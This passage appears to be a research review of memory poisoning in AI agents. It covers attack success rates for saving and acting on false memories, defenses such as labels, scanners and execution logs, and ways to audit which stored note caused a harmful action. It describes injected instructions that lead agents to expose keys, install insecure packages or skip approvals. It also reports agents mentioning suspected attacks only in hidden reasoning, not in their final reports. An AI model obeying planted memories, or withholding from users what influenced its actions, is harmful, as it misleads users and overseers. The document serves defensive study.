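Suppose a stranger emails the shop the false refund policy, and the assistant reads the email with a tool. In the first case, the assistant handles the email and the session ends. The harness can identify the text's source, so it can scan the text, label it as untrusted, and block risky tool calls while the text is in the input.

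On the second path, the assistant also saves a note based on the email, and a later session loads the note. Researchers call this memory poisoning. A defender has four chances to intervene on this path.

| Stage | What a defender can check |
|---|---|
| Reading the email | The full text, the sender and how the email arrived |
| Saving the note | The proposed note beside the email, and whether this sender may set refund policy |
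| Loading the note later | The note and any source information the store kept with it |
| Acting on the note | The proposed refund and the shop's own approval records |

A defender can also run the first and last checks on an ordinary document. Memory adds a check at saving, when the defender can compare the note with its source before the note does any harm. Many harnesses skip this check and store whatever the model writes. The check at loading is weak if consolidation has already removed the record of who sent the content.

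A document can also do lasting damage. If the false policy gets into the shop's search index, the assistant may retrieve it for any matching question. Staff who discover the file can delete it, but a note the assistant made from it will remain in memory.

The path a text takes can also change its rank. *When Context Gets Root* describes how a harness can move text from a tool result into a user or system message when it delegates a task or resumes a saved goal.

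### How often outside text gets saved

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) measured the saving, loading and use of false memories separately. The researchers hid attack text in realistic documents, such as news articles, legal filings and code, to make an assistant save a false memory about its user. Some of these memories were about preferences or beliefs, and others about how an agent should act. The table gives percentages for assistants that write their own memory.

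| Model | Saved a false preference or belief | Saved a false memory about actions | Acted on such a memory later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 97.0 | 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 91.5 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 6.5 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 67.0 | 89 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 81.0 | 82 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2 | 88.5 | 80 |

The last column covers only later requests on a related subject, with the false memory already in the input. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved a false memory about actions, but in 60% of these tests it acted on one. A model that rarely saves false memories may still rely on one that got in some other way.

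Every model saved false memories less often when a separate memory manager decided what to save, but five of the six still saved more than half of the false preferences and beliefs. The manager loaded a false memory in 90–98% of sessions on a related subject and 3–18% of unrelated ones. End to end, attacks meant to change the model's actions succeeded on 3–66% of related requests, depending on the model, and on at most 5% of unrelated ones.

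These figures seem to conflict with another study's results. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) seldom succeeded in making Claude Code and Codex overwrite their own memory files by showing them outside content. These attempts were exploratory, and the paper reports no success rate.

The strength of the attacks probably explains much of the difference. Pulipaka and colleagues refined their attack text automatically over many attempts. A simpler attack made GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 save a false preference or belief at most 4.2% of the time, but it succeeded 62–79% of the time on the other three models. The targets also differed, and an agent may be more reluctant to rewrite a file of standing instructions than to save one more fact about its user.

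### Four ways to write to memory

The way an agent decides what to save also affects its exposure. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four write channels:

- The agent follows an explicit instruction to save something.
- A standing policy in the system prompt tells the agent to save useful information, and the agent judges that a text qualifies.
- The harness shortens a long session, and the model chooses what to keep.
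- The agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure.

Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 attack cases that use these channels. They ran it on two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. In the table, "saved" is the percentage of attacks that put the hostile content into memory, and "used later" is the percentage of those saved entries that influenced a related request in a new session. Ranges cover two types of attack.

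| Write channel | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: used later | Hermes: saved | Hermes: used later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | 18.3–67.9 | 13.8–44.2 | 42.7–76.0 | 86.3–92.8 |
| Standing policy | 8.3–31.7 | 5.9–11.7 | 64.5–73.3 | 35.5–42.1 |
| Shortening a session | 45.1 | 11.3 | 85.2 | 69.9 |
| Saving a procedure | no such channel | no such channel | 58.3 | 61.7 |

Multiplying the two rates for each attack type and averaging the results gives an end-to-end success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Both agents ran the same model, so the difference must come from the software around it.

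Dash and colleagues point to Hermes's freer saving of information and its practice of copying memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw's model has to search for a memory before it can read it. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the system role from that of automatic loading, which guarantees that the model receives the entry.

In many of these cases, the harness had labeled the hostile text as external data and told the agent not to trust it. The agents saved some of it anyway, though Dash and colleagues don't give separate rates for labeled text.

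### Text that is already in the files

For their main experiments, Gadgil and colleagues put the hostile text directly into the agents' memory files. They use "memory" broadly, to include instruction files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md and knowledge files that an agent may update. The agents worked for a fictional software engineer, who gave them ordinary coding and budgeting tasks. The next table shows how often the agent did what the hostile text was meant to make it do in a single session, as a percentage of ten trials.

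| Model | Expose a private key | Install an insecure package | Recommend a particular credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80 | 100 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 30 | 0 | 40 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 80 | 100 |

The stronger models refused the openly dangerous request but usually accepted the insecure package, which looked like a routine project requirement. GPT-5.2's score of 0 for the package is misleading. The model never ran the installation, but it treated the instruction as legitimate and, in one example, copied it into AGENTS.md, which Codex loads in every session.

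Each goal was in a different file, so the table can't show whether the file or the goal made an attack work. Gadgil and colleagues also didn't put the same text in an ordinary document for comparison.

A further test used sequences of three sessions, with an unrelated task between two similar ones. Claude Haiku exposed the key in 60% of first sessions and 100% of last ones. In the first session it had written the dangerous code into a project file, and in the last session that file made the code look normal. Cleaning the memory file alone would have left this second copy in place.

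Claude Opus never exposed the key, but the planted rule was still in the file at the end of all ten sequences. In the credit card test, Opus identified the rule as a likely injection, ignored it and asked the user whether to delete it, although agents in the workspace were instructed to update files without asking. This is cautious, but a weaker model could later read the same file and obey the rule. The Codex models usually deleted the rule about the key and wrote a security rule in its place.

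A low attack rate in one session is therefore not enough to show that an agent has dealt with poisoned memory. The defender also needs to know whether the hostile text is still in memory.

### Ordinary injection defenses

A scanner that checks documents before the agent reads them could protect both paths. Dash and colleagues tested four existing injection defenses on MPBench. PromptArmor, which uses a large language model as a guard, did best, catching 67.7% of attacks and wrongly flagging 1% of harmless texts. PIGuard had fewer false alarms but caught only 38.3% of attacks. The other two flagged about half of the harmless texts.

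PromptArmor caught 84.4% of attacks with recognizable signs, such as a command to save something, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts, past experiences or procedures. Retraining the defenses or adapting them to memory attacks didn't solve the problem. PIGuard's detection rate rose by about 9 points, and PromptArmor's fell by 6.

Pulipaka and colleagues had better results with a scanner that looks for the hostile passage and removes it. The best model scored above 0.96 at locating the passage. But their attack text is an instruction to save a memory, which a scanner can look for. A sentence such as "Refunds above $500 need no approval" would be much harder to flag, since a real policy could contain the same words.

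The same sentence would be just as hard to detect in a document that the assistant reads only once. A missed detection does more harm in memory, because it can affect many later sessions and the original email may never be scanned again.

### Labeling outside text as untrusted

Spotlighting, a technique from 2024, marks outside text throughout so that a model can track where that text came from. *The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026) describes three versions, which put the text between delimiters, add tags to it or encode it.

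Labels can help protect memory if they are present when the agent decides what to save. Pulipaka and colleagues wrapped outside documents in "untrusted content" tags and added a strict reminder not to form memories from them. On attacks aimed at preferences and beliefs, GPT-5.5's saving rate fell from 99.8% to 4.6%, and Claude Sonnet's and Gemini's fell to zero. But GPT-5.4 still saved 69.6% of the false memories, and DeepSeek saved 78.8%. After the researchers adapted the attack to this defense, GPT-5.4's rate rose to 84.0%.

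Adding instructions to the system prompt also gave uneven protection. The best version cut Kimi's rate to 6.2%, but an adapted attack raised it to 64.6%. With these instructions, the assistants still saved memories when users asked directly.

Han tested labels on a different kind of outside text, messages from another agent. A hostile message contained instructions for the receiving agent to install a tool that would leak a decoy file. The weak label identified only the channel the message came through, which was the one between agents. The strong label described the message as untrusted and included a warning not to follow instructions in it, which was repeated in the system prompt.

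The table shows the percentage of attempts in which the model failed to refuse. Each figure combines 100 runs across five Chinese models. This includes the Claude Code figures, so none of the results describe Anthropic's models. In the last column, the message also contained a false claim that it came directly from the user.

| Agent | No label | Weak label | Strong label | Strong label, forged origin |
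|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 84 | 69 | 28 | 23 |
| Claude Code | 74 | 42 | 13 | 52 |
| Hermes | not measured | 72 | 34 | 52 |

The strong label lowered acceptance by 56 points on OpenClaw and 61 on Claude Code. The forged claim undid much of the label's benefit on Claude Code and some of it on Hermes, which fits the evidence on role confusion. The small drop on OpenClaw could easily be chance. Forged text can contradict a label written in ordinary words, so such a label is a weaker defense than checking who actually sent the message.

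The size of the benefit is uncertain because Han ran the unlabeled and labeled tests at different times. In a smaller test, Han ran unlabeled and weakly labeled messages in mixed order on one day. The weak label lowered acceptance by 10 points on OpenClaw and 17 on Claude Code, and neither drop was statistically significant. In the main results, the drops were 15 and 32 points. Han did not retest the strong label this way.

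Strong labels can also interfere with harmless tasks. On OpenClaw, agents completed every harmless task with or without the label, though one kind took 13 to 19 seconds longer with it. On Claude Code, the label cut DeepSeek's success rate at registering a harmless tool from 95% to 15% and GLM's from 100% to 0%. GLM refused, whereas DeepSeek mostly stopped at one of Claude Code's own file protections. MiniMax still completed every task.

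### When memory supports the attack

Han next gave agents a memory of an earlier task of the same kind as the attack, recorded as either a success or a failure. These tests used DeepSeek V4-Pro in four combinations of agent, label and message.

Without any memory, the model failed to refuse 40.0% of the time. This rose to 81.2% with a remembered success and fell to 6.2% with a remembered failure. When both memories were present, the rate was 41.2% or 43.8%, depending on which came first. For Claude Code with a strong label and no forged claim, a remembered success raised acceptance from 10% to 80%.

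Han concludes that memory has a larger effect than any label, but this ranking is uncertain. The 75-point gap between the success and failure memories is larger than the 56- and 61-point drops from the strong label. Compared with having no memory, however, the success memory added 41 points and the failure memory removed 34, both less than those drops. The label results also cover five models, while the memory results cover only one. It is more useful to know that an unlabeled memory can undo much of the protection from a label on the incoming message.

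Memory can also carry a label. In an earlier study, *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026), Han ran 20 attacks that included a remembered success labeled "untrusted", and the model refused every time. The test is small, but it suggests that part of memory's influence comes from how the harness presents it.

### Trust that repetition can't raise

A memory system can also limit how much an entry counts, whatever its wording. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, gives each incoming claim a reliability between 0 and 1:

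reliability = min(provenance, content)

The provenance score depends on the channel that delivered the claim, and the content score depends on how confident the wording sounds. Confident wording can't raise a claim above its channel's limit, but hesitant wording can lower it.

Suppose the shop's policy file has a provenance score of 0.9 and an outside email has 0.2. The file's clear statement that large refunds need approval scores 0.95 for content, so its reliability is min(0.9, 0.95) = 0.9. The email's confident false claim scores 0.96 for content, but its reliability is min(0.2, 0.96) = 0.2.

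Singh's system then updates its belief with Bayes' rule. If only two answers are possible, a claim with reliability r multiplies the odds of its answer by r / (1 − r). Starting from even odds, the policy file makes "approval needed" nine times as likely as "no approval needed". An email judged only by its wording would multiply the odds of the false answer by 0.96 / 0.04 = 24, raising that answer's probability to about 73%. With the email's reliability capped at 0.2, the multiplier is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and the probability of the false answer falls to about 3%.

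Repetition doesn't help an attacker on a channel with a score of 0.5 or less, because each extra copy multiplies the odds by at most 1. In Singh's simulation, 50 false claims never overturned a belief based on four trusted ones. The same 50 claims always succeeded when the system kept the newest value, took the majority value or judged claims by their wording.

The cap fails if a trusted tool has absorbed the hostile text and the system gives the tool's output the same high score as the tool itself. The attack then succeeds every time. Preventing this requires a record of the untrusted source that survives every tool call and rewrite. Singh shows that such a record would restore the protection but doesn't build a general system for keeping one. Consolidation makes this record hard to keep because one note may mix several sources.

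True corrections from low-trust channels also lose influence. Under the formula, a claim from a channel with a score below 0.5 counts as evidence against itself. When Singh sent a reliable source's corrections through a channel with a score of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average. The tests were synthetic, and Singh assigned the channel scores by hand. A real shop would have to set its own scores and vary them by subject, as with stored authority labels.

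### Checking what the agent really did

Some false memories concern the agent's own past actions. An attacker might plant a note that the assistant has already confirmed a manager's approval, so that the assistant skips the check. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) studies such attacks and proposes a filter that looks for suspicious wording.

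Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, found that rewording the false notes defeated this filter. They proposed a defense that doesn't read memory. Trusted software outside the model logs the safety steps it has completed. Each entry contains an authentication code computed from a secret key and the previous entry's code, so an attacker without the key can't add or change entries unnoticed. When the agent wants to skip a safety step, the software looks for a matching entry about the same subject. If it finds none, or if someone has altered the log, it carries out the step.

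This defense was compared with others on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, in simulated tasks involving medical records, question answering and purchases. The table gives percentages for GPT-4o with reworded notes. "Legitimate skips kept" covers cases where the step really had been done.

| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate skips kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Wording filter | 99 | 67 |
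| Detection of unusual entries | 85 | 100 |
| Signed memory entries | 99 | 100 |
| Always repeat the step | 0 | 0 |
| Execution log | 0 | 100 |

Signatures failed because the attacker in these tests controlled a plugin with permission to write to memory. A valid signature showed that an authorized component had written the note, but the note was still false. Provenance records have the same limit, since knowing who wrote a note doesn't establish whether it is true.

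The execution log also stopped every attack on the other two models. With 1,000 entries, a check took about 1.5 milliseconds, or 0.12% of the time a model call takes. Rahman and Kim measured this with the log in working memory, and checks would take longer with permanent storage.

The method protects only the decisions that developers connect to it, and an old entry allows a skip indefinitely unless they add an expiry rule. The shop's refund tool could require a log entry showing that a manager approved that particular refund. A note claiming that approval had been given, or that none was needed, would then not be enough to get a refund.

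Like any limit enforced in code, such a check should work as well against a hostile document as against a hostile memory. It can't stop the assistant from telling a customer the wrong policy, because that involves no logged action.

### Approving what goes into memory

A harness could also hold each proposed memory until a person or a separate program approves it. Gadgil and colleagues recommend explicit review of changes to influential files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md. Dash and colleagues recommend narrower rules about what an agent may save, a source record for every entry, and monitoring of saved entries. Neither group tested review by people, so its success rate and the time it takes are unknown.

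The large gap between OpenClaw and Hermes gives some indirect support for narrower rules. But the agents also load memory differently, and Dash and colleagues didn't measure how much useful information OpenClaw loses by saving less.

Approval would help most if the reviewer could see each note's source. A reviewer who sees that the false refund note came from a stranger's email has an obvious reason to reject it. Reviewing every note would be tedious, so a shop could require approval only for notes about money, permissions or standing rules.

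### What the missing comparison leaves open

Success rates for poisoned memory and injected documents are hard to compare across studies. Karamchandani and colleagues decline to compare rates even among memory attacks, because the studies have different targets, assume different powers for the attacker and define success differently. For example, the 66.7% average for Hermes counts hostile entries saved to memory, while the 90% for Claude Opus counts installations of an insecure package that was already in its files.

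The closest existing tests don't isolate the difference between memory and a labeled document. Han compares labeled and unlabeled memories, which isolates the effect of the label, but doesn't include a document. When a document contained a false memory about actions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 seldom saved it, but the model often acted on a false memory that was already stored. This might be because it trusts memory more, or because saving a note and acting on it are different decisions, or because the document contained extra attack text absent from the memory.

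The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that an unlabeled note with no source is harder to defend against than a labeled document, because later sessions have less information to judge it by. A harness can prevent much of this loss by storing the label and source with each note. Defenders would still need to find and remove every hostile note, including any copies the agent has made in other files.

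## Is memory harder for people to audit and oversee?

Suppose the shop's assistant has paid a customer $620 without a manager's approval. An investigator would want to see which notes the assistant had, find out whether one of them led to the payment, and trace that note to whoever made the claim in it.

People can often view a saved note more easily than they can recover a document that the assistant fetched once. It is hard to show that either one caused the payment. Tracing a note to its origin depends on what the harness recorded when it saved the note, and notes are harder to trace than fetched documents because consolidation so often drops the source.

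### What people can see and change

Memory is arguably easier to oversee than documents. A web page can change after the assistant reads it, and unless the harness kept a copy, nobody can check what the assistant saw. A memory entry stays in the store, in the same words that the model will read. Staff can review it before a session uses it, compare it with earlier versions, and correct or delete it for all later sessions.

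Anthropic's memory for developers' agents comes close to this ideal. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a store of text files that people can read and edit directly. Every change creates a new version, and the session's event log records the agent's reads and writes. According to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*, each version records the kind of change, when it was made and by whom, and a hash (a short code computed from the text). Versions remain for a set period after someone deletes the memory. Developers can also restore an earlier version, according to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*.

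A harness could keep equally good records of documents by saving a copy of every page it fetches, with the address and time. The advantage therefore comes from keeping records, though a memory system has to store its text anyway and a document search does not.

Consumer products offer simpler controls. The table draws on Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* and OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Some of ChatGPT's controls depend on the user's plan and region.

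| | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| What the user can see | Everything remembered, listed by topic | A summary that may omit details, or a list of saved memories in the older version |
| What the user can change | Edit or delete any topic | Correct the summary, delete saved memories, or ask ChatGPT not to mention something |
| Links to the source | Citations when Claude refers to past chats | "Sources" below some responses, which may not show every factor |
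| If the user deletes the original chat | The memory remains | A separate saved memory remains |

OpenAI wrote in an earlier announcement, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, that memories "aren't linked to specific conversations". ChatGPT's Sources feature is an improvement because it shows users which personal details shaped a conversation. But shared links leave the sources out, so a colleague who receives the conversation can't see this information.

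Claude's memory has become easier to read but, in one respect, harder to trace to its sources. The older version kept a summary that dropped information from deleted chats. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, the new version keeps short files that users can edit one at a time. These files remain after the chats they came from are deleted, so a user may find a note whose source no longer exists.

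Employers can see less of Claude's memory than their employees can. On Team and Enterprise plans, an organization's owners can't view or edit a member's memories in the product, and the system doesn't log members' edits to them. Memory entries appear in data exports, so an administrator could look for changes by comparing two exports, but might miss some made in between. These limits protect employees' privacy but make oversight somewhat harder.

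### Memory that people can't read

All of this assumes that memory is readable text. OpenAI lets developers compact conversations that grow too long, and part of the result is encrypted. Vercel's *OpenAI Responses Compaction with AI Gateway* describes the output as the user's messages followed by one "opaque" item that replaces everything else. A developer can store this item and send it back to the model, but can't read it to check whether a rule about refunds survived. If the developer saved the original conversation, they could see what was compacted, but still couldn't tell which parts of it the item preserves.

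A system could also hold memory as saved activations, or in the model's weights after further training. These have no separate entries to compare or delete, and people can inspect them only indirectly. A probe can test for one property at a time, but it doesn't produce a list of remembered claims. Investigators can question the model before and after it learns something, but they will miss anything they don't think to ask about.

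### Whether the agent discloses what it read

Even a readable memory file doesn't show whether the agent acted on it. Anthropic tells Claude Code users that the model treats project instructions and its own notes as context, not as enforced configuration, so it may ignore them. A reviewer will often rely on the agent's own account of its work.

Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026), in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, tested how much that account reveals. They planted a malicious instruction file in a code repository and asked agents to do an ordinary task, filling in a missing section of C or C++ code. The file presented the removal of safety checks as good engineering, worded as a recommendation in one version and as a firm instruction in another. The planted file was CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, so the study doesn't test notes that a model saved.

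They ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the open-source agent OpenCode with Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each completed 36 tasks without the file and with each version of it. A completion counted as secure if it compiled and an input known to crash the faulty code no longer triggered an error.

Claude Code named CLAUDE.md in about two thirds of its final messages. In one, it explained that it had left out extra checks because of an instruction in that file, and warned that a malformed input could still cause a fault. A reviewer who read only that message would have learned about both the file and the weakness.

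OpenCode mentioned the file almost only in its reasoning, which a developer may never read. DeepSeek called the more forceful version an attack in its reasoning in a third of its sessions. The two OpenCode models called the file an attack in 18 sessions, but mentioned it in the final message in only four of them. This resembles the earlier finding that agents rarely tell users about conflicting instructions.

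Models did not reliably write secure code even when they flagged the attack. In one case, DeepSeek's output labeled the file an adversarial instruction to be ignored, but the code was still insecure, although DeepSeek had completed the same task securely without the file. Of the 18 sessions that flagged an attack, three produced insecure code where the run without the file had been secure, and two produced secure code where that run had been insecure.

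These cases don't prove that the file caused the insecure code, and the study is better evidence about disclosure than about harm. The share of secure completions changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, and four of the six changes were increases. In 30 of 204 comparisons, only one of the two completions was secure, and in 15 of those it was the one written with the file. These results look like chance variation, and each agent attempted each task only once per condition.

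The files an agent mentions may also differ from the ones that influenced it, because it can name a file that made no difference or follow one without naming it. Claude Code never called the file an attack, but the researchers saw only a summary of its thinking, so they can't rule out that it was suspicious.

### Judging influence from a recorded run

Investigators can examine what an agent did instead of relying on its explanation. In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) propose MemUse, a method for deciding whether a memory in the input mattered. They applied it to 8,000 runs in which a coding agent with one of three memory systems tried to fix real software problems.

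For each entry, the method reconstructs the exact text the agent received and everything else in the input at that point. Another model, acting as a judge, then looks for an action that the entry can explain and traces its consequences to the end of the run. The method limits which actions it can credit to an entry, so that two copies don't both get credit for one action when the harness delivers the same memory several times.

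The judge can mark a memory entry as "acted on" only if the agent used a specific detail from it that no earlier source had supplied for that purpose, explicitly credited the entry, or changed direction as the entry suggested right after receiving it. An action that merely agrees with the entry isn't enough, because the agent may have already planned it or learned the same thing elsewhere. The judge can mark the influence as "none" only after reading every step the entry could have affected. If the evidence can't separate the entry's influence from another source's, the influence stays undetermined.

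By this standard, most memories had no effect. Most of the entries delivered to the agent were irrelevant to its task, and it didn't use 51–80% of the relevant ones, depending on the system. Across all the runs, it acted on 714 entries. The judge rated 421 of these as helpful, 16 as harmful and 64 as making no difference, and couldn't determine the effect of the other 213.

The presence of a memory in the input is weak evidence that it mattered, and the outcome of the task is weak evidence of whether it helped or did harm. Of 383 runs in which a memory helped, 89 still failed, and of 16 in which a memory did harm, 5 still succeeded. In one of those five, a memory about a different bug led the agent to the wrong part of the program, but the agent recovered and fixed the problem.

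In the shop's case, the investigator would need to check whether the customer had also claimed in the current chat that large refunds need no approval. If so, the recorded run might not show whether the assistant relied on the chat or the note. Part of the mistake was that the assistant never asked a manager, and an omission like this may be harder to trace to a memory than an edit that copies a specific detail from one.

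Xu and colleagues say their method describes what happened in a run but doesn't establish what would have happened without the memory. Software confirms that the judge read the required evidence, but not that it interpreted the evidence correctly. In these tests the judge also received the correct solution to each task, which an investigator would often lack.

### Removing a document to find the cause

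A more direct test is to remove the suspect text and run the task again. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) propose this in *The Misattribution Gap* for cases where an organization might blame a model and retrain it, but leave the real cause in the model's memory.

In their setup, three agents work together on financial or medical reports and draw on a shared store. An attacker uploads a document that looks like a compliance policy and leads the agents to include customer or patient identifiers that the real rules prohibit. The store doesn't record who uploaded it. The researchers collected 64 cases in which such a document had caused a violation, then tested whether three existing methods could identify the cause.

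Only one of the three attribution methods traced all 64 cases to the model, although the paper reports this as the result for the attribution system. Another method traced 32 cases to the model and 32 to memory, and the third classified every case as ambiguous. The methods were developed to find which agent and which step caused a failure, so choosing between memory and the model was a new task for them.

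Ahad and colleagues also offer a proof that auditing the model can't distinguish a poisoned memory from a badly trained model. The proof assumes that nothing in the logs reveals the planted document, because it reads like a real policy and passes the safety filters. But their logs include the retrieved text, so an investigator could read the document and ask who approved it. The investigator could also run the same model with an empty memory store. In tests of the main model, its reasoning also cited the planted document as an authority for 59 of 65 documents, which would have been a strong lead.

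Their own test, Counterfactual Composition Testing, works as follows:

1. Run the task three times to confirm that the violation usually recurs.
2. Sort the stored entries by how often the agents retrieve them.
3. Remove the most frequently retrieved entry and run the task three more times.
4. If the violation disappears in most of those runs, name that entry as the cause. Otherwise put it back and remove the next one.

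The test found the planted document in 21 of the 24 attack scenarios where the violation recurred, and it raised no false alarms in 14 harmless scenarios. These figures come from the last of six rounds of testing. Between rounds, the researchers adjusted the procedure and replaced one of the documents. Two earlier rounds each produced one false alarm.

All three misses involved gpt-oss-20b and medical records. The model kept including patient identifiers after the document was gone because it had learned the pattern from earlier reports in the store. The dangerous code that Claude Haiku copied into a project file would cause the same problem.

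How well this would work elsewhere is uncertain. The agents ran on models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, nearly all the experiments used one software framework, and the researchers chose documents that reliably caused a clear violation. With three runs per removal, searching a store of 100 notes could take up to 303 runs, and a rare mistake would need many more. If two notes each cause the same mistake, removing either one alone changes nothing. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since 20 notes have more than a million combinations. The shop would also need a simulated payment system so that repeating the task didn't pay real refunds.

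The attacker in this study uploaded a document to a searchable store, which could also happen with an ordinary document index. The results therefore show that failures can be hard to trace when stored text has no source, but they don't show that failures are harder to trace in memory than in documents.

### Tracing a note to its origin

A removal test can identify the note that caused a payment, but not who supplied the claim in it or whether they had the authority to make it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, distinguishes what influenced an action from the evidence that supports it. For example, a false memory can cause an action without giving valid support for it.

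Memories are easier to trace to the task that produced them when the software logs when each one was created. In *Delivered, Not Used*, such logs linked all 194 helpful entries from one memory system, and 138 of 143 from another, to an earlier task in the same series. In the third system, two entries accounted for 7 of the 10 harmful uses, so a maintainer could start with those. But knowing which session wrote a note doesn't establish whether its claim came from a customer, a web page or the model's own guess.

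The next table combines the fields in Anthropic's version records with the other information an investigator would need. The example is the customer's remark about the holiday sale, and the dates and numbers are invented.

| Field | Refund example |
|---|---|
| Entry and version | Note 412, version 2 |
| Text given to the model | "Refunds above $500 need no approval." |
| Original words | "I think someone told me last December that refunds above $500 need no approval during the holiday sale." |
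| Source | Customer, chat 8831, message 6 |
| Source authority | May change their own delivery address, but not refund policy |
| Writer | The assistant, during consolidation of chat 8831 |
| Dates | Customer's remark and first version: March 3, 2026. Current version: March 10 |
| Scope | December 2025 holiday sale only |
| Changes | Version 2 dropped "during the holiday sale" |
| Checks | None. The current refund policy contradicts the note |
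| Integrity | Hash of each version, stored where the assistant can't change it |
| Use | Loaded on May 14 as a developer message, before the $620 refund |
| Evidence of influence | With the note removed, the assistant asked for approval in three of three simulated runs |

With this record, an investigator could see that the customer had no authority over refund policy and that a later rewrite removed the restriction to one sale. The last two rows belong in a log linked to the note, since they grow each time a session loads the note.

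Anthropic's version records include the text, the changes, the times, the writer and the hash. When an agent makes a change, the record includes the session but not the person who started it, so the investigator must open the session to look for the original remark. The shop's own software would have to record most of the rest. It should copy the message number and the speaker's role directly from the chat, because a model filling in these fields could repeat the mistakes it made when writing the note.

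Someone who can edit both the notes and the log could also make a false history look genuine. Wang and colleagues found few reports of records that would reveal such tampering, though they chose their sources by following citations and may have missed some systems.

Detailed records also conflict with privacy, because the shop has to keep the customer's exact words. Anthropic lets developers redact an old version, which removes its text and its hash. The shop could then use that record to show that an entry had existed, but not what the assistant had read.
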